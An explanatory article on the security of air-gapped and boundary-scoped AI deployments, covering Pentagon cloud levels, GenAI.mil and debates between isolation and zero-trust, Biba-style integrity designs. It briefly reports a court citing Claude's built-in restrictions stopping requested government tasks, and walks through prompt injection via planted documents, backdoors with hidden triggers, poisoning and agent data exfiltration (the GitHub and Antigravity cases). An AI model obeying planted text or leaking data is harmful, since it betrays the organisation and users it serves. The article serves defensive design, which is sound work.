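# Security of air-gapped and boundary-scoped AI deployments

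## How closed AI deployments work and what can go wrong inside them

Armed forces, intelligence services, hospitals, banks, power companies and other organisations that handle secret or sensitive material often want to use a large language model without sending that material to an outside company. Many of them run the model on a network that the public internet cannot reach, or inside a boundary that data may not leave without permission.

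The term "closed deployment" covers both air-gapped and boundary-scoped AI systems. An air-gapped system, the stricter of the two, has no physical connection to outside networks, and data crosses only by a manual step, such as a technician carrying a disk between rooms. A boundary-scoped system is connected to a network, but the organisation confines it to an approved set of machines, users and data.

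Security specialists usually sort the harms to such a system under three aims: confidentiality, which concerns who can read information; integrity, which means that nobody has wrongly altered it; and availability, which means that the system works when people need it. Isolation serves confidentiality most directly, since a thief gains little from a file that cannot leave the building. Its value for the other two aims is less clear. A language model responds to whatever text reaches it, and a closed network still contains a lot of text that people wrote, copied or imported. The system's internal attack surface consists of the documents, models, software, tools, accounts and import routes through which someone can influence it from within.

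Specialists disagree about how far isolation secures a system. Some regard it as the main safeguard, others would still distrust everything inside the boundary, and others worry that fixes reach isolated systems too late.

### Degrees of isolation

A fully air-gapped network has no wired or wireless link to anything outside, and technicians remove or disable any radio hardware in its computers. Data can enter on removable media, in new equipment or by typing, and it can leave by the same means or on paper. Researchers have also made infected computers leak data to nearby receivers by radio, sound and heat, though an attacker must first get malicious software onto the isolated machine. An air-gapped network can serve thousands of people across several sites, because the gap surrounds the whole network and the machines inside it can exchange data freely.

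A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass between networks in one direction only. In its simplest form, it is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no path for light to return. The one-way restriction is physical, so it holds even if attackers control the computers on both sides. A network with a diode is not strictly air-gapped, because it is still connected to another network. If the diode points inwards, documents and software updates can enter while nothing leaves through that link. If it points outwards, a dam operator can publish water levels without giving anyone a way to send commands to the floodgates. The diode does not inspect content, so malicious documents can cross it unless separate software filters the traffic.

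The traditional rule for classified systems lets data move up from a less secret network with few checks but requires strict review before anything moves down. Operators of industrial safety systems often guard more against incoming data, because a false command worries them more than a leaked reading. An organisation that puts a language model on a classified network inherits the classified rule, which was written to keep secrets in and offers little help against bad text coming from outside.

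On a segmented internal network, firewalls divide an organisation's network into zones, and the AI system may exchange data only with certain zones. The firewall rules determine what enters and leaves, and administrators can change them or get them wrong. Staff usually read outside email at the same desks, so every attachment they save to a shared folder brings in outside text.

An accredited cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial provider runs separately from its public service, with government approval to hold certain kinds of data. Users' questions and files enter the region, along with the provider's updates, and answers, logs and monitoring data leave it. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA's) manual for the Pentagon's cloud customers, requires a system's owner to register the network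 services the system uses and place the system on an allowlist for inbound and outbound traffic. DISA also restricts administrator roles for sensitive data to US citizens, nationals and other "U.S. persons". Customers must be able to encrypt stored data with keys that they alone control, partly to limit what the provider's employees could read. If a cloud application cannot support this, the customer must analyse the risk before moving data into it, and the responsible official must accept that risk.

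### One request, from question to log

Suppose a supply officer on a closed military network wants to know which depots are running short of an engine part. The officer logs in with a smartcard, and the chat application checks their identity and permissions. It then begins to assemble the model's input from the developers' standing instructions, any earlier conversation, and the officer's question.

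Next, the system searches for relevant documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. A common technique turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Before passing the results to the model, a carefully designed system removes any passages the officer isn't allowed to read. If the search instead runs under a single account that can read everything, the answer may draw on a compartment the officer can't access, meaning a body of information restricted to named people on the same network.

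The model now receives one long stretch of text. Labels may mark which parts came from the developers, the officer and a depot report. But how closely the model follows those labels depends on its training, and nothing in the underlying computation forces it to treat the report only as information.

If the reports are a week old, the model can call a tool, which is a program or data service such as a stock database or an email sender. The model writes a structured request, the application runs it under some account, and the result goes back into the model's input. An agent is a model that uses tools this way over several steps instead of only answering. The account's permissions affect how much harm an error can do. An agent that can only read the stock database may give the officer a wrong answer, while one that can also place orders may send the parts to the wrong depot before anybody reads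 the answer.

Finally, the application displays the reply and logs the question, the passages, the tool calls and the results. Investigators need this log to work out why a model did something odd. The log also gathers sensitive material in one place, so the organisation has to protect it as carefully as the source documents. If the application saves conversations for later use, text from one request can reappear in the model's input a month later.

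### One update, from the outside in

A closed network still needs new software, new documents and, occasionally, a new model. Each approved way of bringing them in is an import route. The new model may be an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers set during training) so that customers can run it on their own machines.

Staff outside the boundary download the files and check the developer's digital signature, which shows that nobody has changed them since signing. They scan the files for known malicious code and copy them to a clean disk. Someone then carries the disk to an import station, where a second team scans it again. If the site has an inward-facing diode, the files cross that one-way link instead. The receiving computer cannot request a damaged piece again, so the sender has to send some of the data more than once.

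Administrators then install the model on a test system, try it on sample questions and confirm that document search and tools still work. DISA similarly advises testing its own security settings first, warning that untested changes can make a live system lose functions it needs. Once the responsible official accepts the risk, administrators move users to the new version and keep the old one in case they need to switch back.

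A signature identifies who released a model file and a virus scan looks for malicious code, but neither reveals much about how the model will behave. That behaviour is encoded in billions of numbers that no virus scanner can interpret, so the organisation has to judge it by testing. Testers can try only a small share of the inputs that users and documents will supply.

Some changes to a model happen inside the deployment and never pass through the import route. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service in which US agencies train open models on their own data, own the resulting weights and keep refining them with feedback from live operations. This keeps the data away from an outside provider, but anyone who can alter the data or the feedback has some influence over the next version of the model.

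### The main kinds of attack

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In the supply officer's case, an attacker might use a line in a depot report to make the model leave one depot out of its answer, or send the stock list to someone through the email tool. The attacker doesn't need an account on the AI system, only a way to get a document into a place where the search will find it. They may have written that document months earlier, outside the air-gapped network. A false answer damages integrity, and an email to the wrong colleague damages confidentiality even if it never leaves the network.

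Poisoning means planting false or malicious material in a model's training data, document store or memory. The material need not contain instructions. A forged maintenance notice with the wrong pressure limit can cause harm if the model repeats the figure to a mechanic. If the notice is in a document store, deleting it stops further harm. Poisoned training data is harder to undo because deleting it does not remove its effect on the model's weights, so the organisation may have to retrain the model or return to an older version.

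A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for everyone except a team working on one named project. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the weights directly, and ordinary tests will probably miss it because the testers do not know the trigger. Cutting the network connection does not disarm it, because the trigger can be a date or a common phrase in a document rather than a signal from outside.

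In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker alters something the organisation obtains from a supplier, such as a model, a software library, a tool or a chip. The organisation then brings the altered product in through its own import route. If the attacker altered the files before the supplier signed them, the signature will be valid. Defenders therefore rely on provenance, the record of where a document, model or program came from and who has changed it. This record helps only if it goes back to before the tampering.

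This technical meaning differs from the Pentagon's use of "supply chain risk" for the AI company Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the designation followed a contract dispute in which the company wanted limits on mass surveillance of citizens and fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted to use the company's AI for all lawful purposes. A federal district judge ruled against the designation in August 2026, and litigation continued in September.

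Any of these attacks can reduce availability. For example, a corrupted update can stop the model from loading, or a planted instruction can trap an agent in a loop. Closed networks may be less able than public services to absorb the extra load, since an isolated site cannot temporarily rent more chips. Computing power is already a concern even without an attacker. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that the department lacked capacity.

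### The Pentagon's impact levels

The US Defense Department currently sorts cloud services into four impact levels. DISA's companion manual for cloud companies, the *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), bases the level on how sensitive the information is and how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do.

| Level | Information | Required confidentiality and integrity | Connection |
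|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other uncontrolled unclassified information | Moderate | The provider's internet connection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Moderate | A defence gateway to the provider's network |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | High | A defence gateway to the provider's network |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | High | None outside the cloud, or a link to Secret networks |

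DISA assesses availability only against the baseline that applies across the federal government, and a customer who needs higher availability must require it in the contract.

Officials also speak of Level 7, which the two manuals do not define. The manuals stop at Secret, and DISA notes that the intelligence community offers approved clouds for higher classifications. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

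A cloud system approved at a high impact level is not necessarily air-gapped. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has approval at Levels 4 and 5 for its GovCloud regions and at Level 6 for a separate Secret Region. Even a Level 6 system may join SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network. STIG Viewer's *V-259878* (2024), a copy of the relevant rule, requires such a system to go through the same connection process as any other part of that network. A model there may be unreachable from the internet and still take in documents from a very large number of people.

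### Closed deployments in use

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, is the largest well-documented example, and it is boundary-scoped. The War Department (2025), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, certified at Level 5. The launch announcement also advertised document retrieval and answers grounded in Google Search, a public search engine, so the system is not air-gapped, however well its data is protected. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined the platform at the same level on 31 August 2026.

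Text can reach the models on GenAI.mil in several other ways. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists file uploads and persistent chat histories among the platform's features. The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, is also connecting the platform to data from GAMECHANGER, a search engine with more than 50,000 defence policy documents. This helps staff find policy faster, but it also makes the accuracy of the answers they get depend on who can add to or edit those documents.

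The latest user figures conflict. Harper reported that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day. In *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, Graham (2026) reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer, speaking that same week, cited more than 2 million users in a single week. A weekly total cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged in, so the officials must have counted different things or used data from different dates. By either figure, more than half of the workforce has tried the platform.

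It is less clear how much the models can do there. The department says it has hundreds of thousands of agents, yet one official complained to Vincent about not being able to build agents, connect other software to the platform or use it inside an email inbox. Without these tools, the official's work takes longer, but an attacker also can't use them to turn a misleading answer into an action.

On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement is better evidence of intent than of use, because the department gave no start dates and Breaking Defense found that some of the companies were still settling contract details. Federal News Network's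 *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported a parallel plan to extend GenAI.mil to both levels. In September, Mazol described the spread of frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks as still to come.

Before the May agreements, Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks through Maven, a military data and targeting platform from the software company Palantir. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other suppliers, one of its under secretaries told reporters including Vincent. The department can therefore replace the commercial models on these networks, though the change took months.

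Palantir announced an air-gapped service with NVIDIA's Nemotron models in June 2026. The companies are marketing it beyond defence, to agencies in energy, healthcare, agriculture and transport, and the suggested uses include food safety and interstate highways. Mitchell names no agency that is running the service, so this is better evidence of a civilian market than of actual use.

In the conference talk *AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a software architect at Systematic in Romania describes taking an AI service from demonstration to production in an air-gapped defence environment. The models run locally and call tools without outside infrastructure. Her team could not fix a model's invented answers by switching to a different online service, and it had to arrange human oversight within the same closed network.

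## The case for isolation as the main safeguard

An organisation that uses an outside AI service has to send it questions that may themselves be secret. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) start from this problem in *Securing Intelligence* and recommend air-gapped AI for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. They wrote the report at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, with sponsorship from the Air Force's AI Accelerator programme. In their view, cloud providers see everything their customers ask, foreign providers create legal risks, and an organisation that runs its own model keeps control of it.

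### What a cloud provider can see

A question can reveal a lot to a provider even if nobody there means any harm. An analyst who asks about fuel supplies at one port reveals which port matters. Encryption protects the question in transit, but the provider's computers ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can process it. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that prompts reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as clear text. Document search gives the service an indirect view of a larger private database, and fine-tuning (training an existing model further on the customer's own examples) means uploading even more data.

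Microsoft promises not to train its base models on customers' prompts, and customers can choose where it processes their data. Under its "data zone" option, though, network traffic travels through the company's global infrastructure. Customers mostly have to take such promises on trust. If the model runs behind an air gap, the provider never receives the prompts.

Viggh and Tsagaratos cite a 2023 leak at Samsung Electronics. Gordon writes in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023) that one employee reportedly uploaded confidential source code while asking ChatGPT to help fix a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes written. At the time, OpenAI could use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) reported that Samsung feared that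 data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete, and that the services might disclose it to other users. The company temporarily banned tools like ChatGPT and promised to build some of its own.

Staff caused the leak while trying to do their jobs, with no attacker involved. But Gordon does not report that the code reached a competitor, and Samsung has since returned to outside services. Kim (2026), in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*, reports that its Device eXperience division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to staff in June 2026, after a pilot with about 2,500 people. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all the company's employees in Korea would get ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version with extra data protection and access controls. Samsung evidently considered these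 protections good enough for much of its work. That weakens the case for isolation more for ordinary businesses than for armed forces, because no contract can make a leaked war plan secret again.

The legal argument for isolation is that keeping data on site avoids restrictions on where it may be sent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, but it allows them under certain conditions, so compliance does not require an air gap. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes an on-site system at University Hospital Bonn in Germany, which runs open-weight models on a single server in the hospital's data centre. The hospital's data protection and information security officers approved the system for records that still identify patients, and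 it now serves more than 10,000 employees.

Local models can also be much smaller. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes one small enough to train and run on a single graphics processor, so a plant could do both offline.

### Control over the model

A cloud customer can lose access to a model overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department barred it from providing them to any foreign national. A copy already running inside a closed network could have kept working if it did not need to contact the company's servers.

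Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon offers some evidence that a supplier can do little once its model is inside a customer's systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it could neither see nor shut down its models after the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the Pentagon could test them first. MeriTalk reported that the district judge who ruled for Anthropic in August also found that the company had no hidden access to models in national security systems.

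But hosting a model does not give an organisation full control over its behaviour. In September, the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court pointed to restrictions the company builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. If such restrictions are in the weights, they remain when the model is moved to an isolated network. Hidden biases, which Viggh and Tsagaratos list among the dangers of cloud models, remain too.

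### A remote attack, step by step

To steal the stock records that the supply officer's AI system can read, a foreign intelligence service working remotely would have to reach the system, send it instructions, receive results and extract the data.

| Step | Air-gapped network | Boundary-scoped cloud region |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the system | Stops it, because no network path leads in | Stops strangers if only approved networks can connect, but not someone using a stolen account or an infected staff computer |
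| Send instructions | Stops live commands, but not text inside imported files | Stops direct commands from strangers, but not text in emails, uploads or search results |
| Receive results | Stops it, unless someone inside reports back | Blocks unapproved destinations, but an approved service may carry a reply |
| Extract data | Stops network transfers, but not removable media, paper or people | Blocks unapproved destinations, but not misuse of approved ones |

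Attackers usually reach a system through a login page or software flaw that is exposed to the internet. An air-gapped system exposes neither. A Pentagon cloud region at Level 4 or 5 is behind a defence gateway, so outsiders cannot connect to it directly, but an attacker who takes over an approved user's computer can use whatever that user is allowed to use.

An air gap is less effective at keeping out malicious instructions. An attacker can no longer enter commands directly and observe the results, but can still put instructions in a document that somebody might import. A boundary-scoped system with live web search is more exposed, since an ordinary query could bring a hostile page into the model's input.

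Isolation makes a planted document harder to write because attackers can't see its results. They often need several attempts to find wording that works, and they improve it by studying their failures. Across an air gap, they have to get the whole attack right in advance. If the site uses an open-weight model, they can practise on their own copy, but they probably won't know exactly which documents and tools surround the site's copy.

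To steal data, an attacker needs a way out of the network with enough capacity to carry it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI companies that want to protect their most valuable models from foreign governments. Under the draft, the whole development network sits behind an air gap, and the weights stay in an inner zone with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if other defences fail.

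This approach suits large files. DeepSeek-R1, which the Bonn hospital used in its pilot, has 671 billion parameters, which would take up about 335 gigabytes at half a byte each. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, an attacker would need about a month to copy them, but a one-page list of informants would get through in a fraction of a second. Organisations whose secrets fit on a page therefore need to close the route altogether, as an air gap does.

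### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can also trick an organisation's own agent into stealing the data. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this is possible when the agent can read private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that models cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

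In one of Willison's examples, a tool connected agents to GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. The tool could read a user's private code and public problem reports, which anyone can file, and it could submit changes that other people could see. An attacker could therefore file a report containing hidden instructions and have the agent copy private material into a public place.

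Willison lists similar attacks on more than a dozen products since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Willison did not propose air gaps, and he was writing mainly for people who combine tools from different sources. Still, these fixes support the case for isolation, because an air gap closes that route for every agent on the network at once.

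Isolation works even if the model is completely fooled. If a depot report contained a hidden instruction to send the stock records abroad, the supply officer's agent would make the request, but the network would have no path to the address, so the records would stay inside.

Removing the connection an attack needs blocks every attempt, however it is worded. Filters that try to recognise malicious text offer a weaker guarantee. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a roughly 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

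A boundary-scoped system can come close to this isolation with firewall rules. Bonn's system rejects outbound traffic by default, with narrow exceptions for a few internal services, such as the one that checks staff logins. Automated tests confirm that the rules work, and the software shuts itself down if a forbidden route opens. Nowak and colleagues rely on the same barrier against malicious model files and compromised software packages, which might run hidden code but should be unable to send patient data out. They suggest the barrier could also contain future agents.

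The system passed its automated tests, and monitoring found no breach of the boundary during a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists. This shows that the design is practical in a working hospital, but it is weak evidence that the boundary would hold against a determined attacker, who would look for routes the tests missed.

An approved service can be one of those routes. In a later post, Willison describes a demonstration attack by the security company PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Instructions in one-pixel type on a web page got the tool's AI to collect login credentials and send them out through a browser. An agent in a cloud region could leak data similarly if its allowlist included a site the attacker could read. On an air-gapped network, the agent could still pass restricted material to the wrong colleague, but a foreign attacker would need that colleague's help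 to get it out.

### Fewer possible attackers

Anyone with an email account can send a malicious document to thousands of people at almost no cost, and can do so from a country that will not extradite the sender. Planting a memory stick in a guarded building requires somebody who can get near the building. Recruiting an employee may take months, and both methods carry a risk of arrest. An attacker may need ten separate operations to enter ten sites.

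Suppose 10,000 groups could attack an online system and only 20 could get something into an air-gapped one. Even if each of those 20 were 50 times as likely to succeed as a typical online attacker, the air-gapped system would suffer a tenth as many successful attacks. The real numbers are unknown, but in this example isolation would still reduce successful attacks if several times as many groups could reach the air-gapped system.

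Advances in AI may widen that gap. Axios reported in April that heads of US agencies were scrambling to protect their systems from attacks using Anthropic's Mythos model. AI that finds software flaws lets more people carry out skilled remote attacks, but it helps them less with getting a disk past a guard.

But the attackers who remain are the most capable. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes levels of protection against attackers ranging from amateurs, through crime syndicates and insiders, to a state that has made the defended organisation a priority target. For the highest level, Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Some isolated networks have been breached. Isolation may reduce the number of thefts more than the expected loss, because the attackers it fails to stop are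 often the ones who most want the secrets.

The argument from numbers is also weaker for planted documents. A stranger can email a false maintenance notice to a supplier without knowing that an air gap exists, and an employee may later import it with a batch of manuals.

### Concessions and possible counter-evidence

Companies that sell closed systems tend to make the case for isolation most simply, while the engineers who design these systems usually add more qualifications. In *Cloudera's Rob Gilman on Private AI, Airgapped Environments* (Lyons-Burt, 2026), for example, a sales executive at the data company Cloudera calls isolation "foundational" for work with classified intelligence.

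Thiergart and colleagues require organisations to hold all outside data in a separate area until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it. They concede that the best available methods cannot reliably detect malicious content from sophisticated attackers. Nowak and colleagues say that local hosting does not guarantee security, and their hospital deletes chats within 30 days. But they trust data from internal clinical databases, which seems optimistic, since patient files often contain letters from other clinics.

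Isolation also makes a system less useful. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes running valuable models in heavily partitioned sites with data diodes, and judges that organisations could build these sites with proven technology. But limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper from the security training company SANS, describes newer designs that treat isolation as "a control objective rather than a fixed condition". Under that approach, a cloud region could provide some of the same protection with less inconvenience, as long as its controls worked.

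Supporters also accept that a model can do harm without any data leaving. If errors and sabotage harmed organisations more than theft does, isolation would be hard to defend as the main safeguard, though it might still be useful.

The case would also be weaker if isolated networks lost data about as often as connected networks holding equally valuable secrets. The secrets must be equally valuable because the most closely guarded networks attract the strongest attackers. Frequent leaks through approved exports would also weaken the case, since attackers could then get data out without defeating the air gap. For businesses, isolation would look like poor value if they used cloud services for a long time without serious leaks. Samsung's return to outside services is an early test of this.

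## The case for distrusting what is inside the boundary

A folder on a secret network can hold documents written by a cleared officer, a parts supplier and a stranger whose web page somebody saved. A model can draw on any of these documents. An organisation can decide whether to trust a document or program by its location or by its provenance, meaning its recorded history. Specialists who distrust what is inside the boundary think closed deployments rely far too much on location.

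Their view draws on zero trust, a security doctrine under which nobody gets access just for being on the internal network. Every person, device and program must prove its identity and permissions at each request. Following the doctrine's slogan, "assume breach", designers plan as if an attacker were already inside and try to limit what that attacker could reach. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) applies zero trust to AI agents. It warns that organisations cannot manage agents they have not counted, and compares the problem to the personal devices that employees once brought to work.

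Zero trust usually checks who is making a request, which is not enough for a language model. The supply officer in the earlier example, who asks about engine parts, has the right smartcard, the right computer and permission to read every depot report that the search returns. Every check succeeds, but an instruction hidden in one of those reports still reaches the model. Zero trust therefore has to cover whoever wrote the text as well as the person asking.

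### Instructions and data in one stream

The UK government's cyber security adviser, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a widely applicable version of this argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director there, compares attacks on language models with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website inserts visitors' text directly into these commands, so a visitor who types SQL can add a command of their own and perhaps copy the whole database. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

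A language model has no such separate channel, as the supply officer's request showed. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Training, labels and filters make an attack less likely to work, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely. David C advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

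A model has the same weakness in a public cloud and on an air-gapped network, although experiments with planted text are needed to show how often attackers can exploit it. People also fall for forged orders, so armies and banks require a second signature for important decisions. David C's main recommendation is a similar safeguard, using ordinary software with fixed rules to limit what the model can do.

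### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

The theory behind this dispute is about fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer that held files of different classifications. In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), Bell and LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, began a mathematical model of how to do this safely. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), by their colleague Ken Biba, addressed a different problem: how to stop people and programs from wrongly changing information.

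Both models divide a computer system into subjects, such as a program working for a user, and objects, such as a file. Bell and LaPadula give each subject and object a secrecy level, and Biba adds an integrity level, based on how much damage someone could do by sabotaging the information.

| Rules | A program may read from | A program may write to |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (Bell and LaPadula) | Its own secrecy level or lower | Its own secrecy level or higher |
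| Integrity (Biba's strict version) | Its own integrity level or higher | Its own integrity level or lower |

The secrecy rule for writing prevents even a general from writing a public notice, because a malicious program running on the general's behalf could copy secrets into it. With both secrecy rules in force, information can only move upwards, even if programs misbehave. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), the third report in the series, exempts trustworthy programs from the writing rule, but only after somebody has demonstrated that they will not leak, which nobody knows how to do for a large language model.

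Biba's strict rules are the mirror image. They let reliable information flow down to less important uses and stop unreliable information from flowing up. Young calls them the only one of Biba's three policies with much lasting influence in *Modeling Integrity*, a lecture at the University of Texas. Microsoft brought a version of the idea to ordinary computers in Windows Vista by running the web browser at a low integrity level, so that an attacker who took over the browser should still have been unable to change system files.

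Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules can conflict with Biba's strict integrity rules when a secret network imports a supplier's unclassified manual. The assistant on that network has a high secrecy level, so Bell and LaPadula's rules let it read the manual. But if officers use the assistant to order aircraft parts, it also needs a high integrity level. Biba's rules then forbid it from reading the manual, which nobody on the network has verified.

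Using one label for both secrecy and integrity does not solve this. The secrecy rule lets a program read only files at or below its own level, and the integrity rule lets it read only files at or above that level, so a program that obeys both can read only files at exactly its own level. As Ray (2018) explains in a course at Colorado State University, information then stops flowing between levels, and the remedy is to give everything two independent labels. To explain why the two must differ, MITRE's report gives the example of a database of interstate roads. Many people should be able to read it because it is useful for routine work, but hardly anyone should be able to change it because military planners would depend on it in an emergency.

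The objection to trusting documents because of where they are stored is that a classification marking indicates only how secret a document is, and people easily treat it as a sign of reliability too. A secret report may contain a rumour, and an unclassified document such as a published tide table may be very accurate.

### Two gentler versions

Biba's strict rules would make a document assistant nearly useless, because much of what people want it to read comes from less reliable sources. The report also describes a "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least reliable thing it has read. If *I(s)* is the program's level and *I(o)* is the file's, the program's new level is min(*I(s)*, *I(o)*). An assistant that starts at level 3 and opens a level 1 manual drops to level 1 and can no longer change anything at level 2 or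 3.

Biba proved that, under this policy, information cannot gain integrity by passing from program to program. A program that reads a file ends up at or below that file's integrity level and can write only to files at or below its own level, so the last file in a chain can never have a higher level than the first.

The disadvantage is that a program can lock itself out of files it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it. MITRE called this "rather disagreeable behavior". It was a serious drawback for the long-running programs of 1977, but it might be less serious with a chat assistant, because the officer can open a new conversation, as long as the assistant doesn't carry over notes from the old one.

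Under the third version, the ring policy, a program can read anything and keep its level. Lecture slides from Purdue University note that this assumes the program processes its inputs correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program that accepts only numbers within a set range. Organisations that let a model read everything while keeping all its permissions have in effect adopted the ring policy for a kind of program that can wrongly treat its input as an order.

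### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with little authority tricks into misusing its greater authority. Suppose an office program can write to any folder on a server and lets users choose where to save their reports. A clerk who cannot open the payroll file types its name as the destination, and the program overwrites it. No permission check failed, because the clerk was allowed to use the program and the program was allowed to write to the file. Programmers can fix this by making the program check the clerk's permissions before saving.

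A common way to secure an AI assistant, based on the same logic, is to give it exactly the rights of its user. This stops the supply officer from using the assistant to read another compartment. It protects much less against whoever planted a false depot report. That person may have no right to order parts or read the officer's email, but the assistant can do both, so if it follows the planted text, the attacker can use the officer's rights. This makes a general's assistant a more attractive target than a clerk's.

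David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because programmers cannot fix the confusion as they could in the office program, and therefore recommends designing for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. The NCSC article also includes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's.

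This is close to Biba's low-water mark, with permissions in place of integrity levels. If the supply officer's assistant reads a report by a depot clerk, it should then be able to do only what both the officer and the clerk are allowed to do. If it reads a supplier's manual, it can still answer the officer's question, but it should not place an order or send an email in the same conversation. Designers have since built systems that track information in roughly this way.

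The rule works only if the system knows who wrote each passage. Biba faced the same problem. His MITRE report compares direct threats to an assault with a knife and indirect threats to poison in food. A guard can stop the knife by watching who comes near, but stopping the poison requires knowing where the food came from and everyone who handled it.

Current advice on closed systems is incomplete. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, a January 2026 commentary by a government contractor's director of innovation, recommends tagging every passage in a document store with its classification, compartments, access list and source system. Most of those tags control who may read the passage. Only the source system helps a reader judge whether to believe it, and that tag identifies only where the passage was stored. If a depot clerk pastes two paragraphs from a supplier's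 manual into a report, the tag will name the depot's reporting system, not the supplier.

### The model as a powerful insider

Some advocates of this view extend the distrust to the model itself. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat every advanced model, closed or open-weight, as they would treat a powerful employee, because anyone capable who has access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. His argument does not assume that models are malicious.

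Engineers can usually trace a fault in traditional software to particular lines of code, but they cannot yet trace a model's decision to particular training data or weights, whatever assurances the supplier gives. Nadella therefore wants "to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company could buy the model from anyone, but the company would decide what the model may access and do, and would enforce those decisions with software outside the model. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

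In the supply officer's case, the developers' instructions might tell the model never to order more than 50 parts, but a planted document could cause the model to ignore that instruction. If the ordering system itself rejects any order above 50, the limit still applies. Nadella traces this principle to the 1970s, and Biba's report contains a version of it called the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access, that no unauthorised person or program can alter, and that has been proved to behave as specified.

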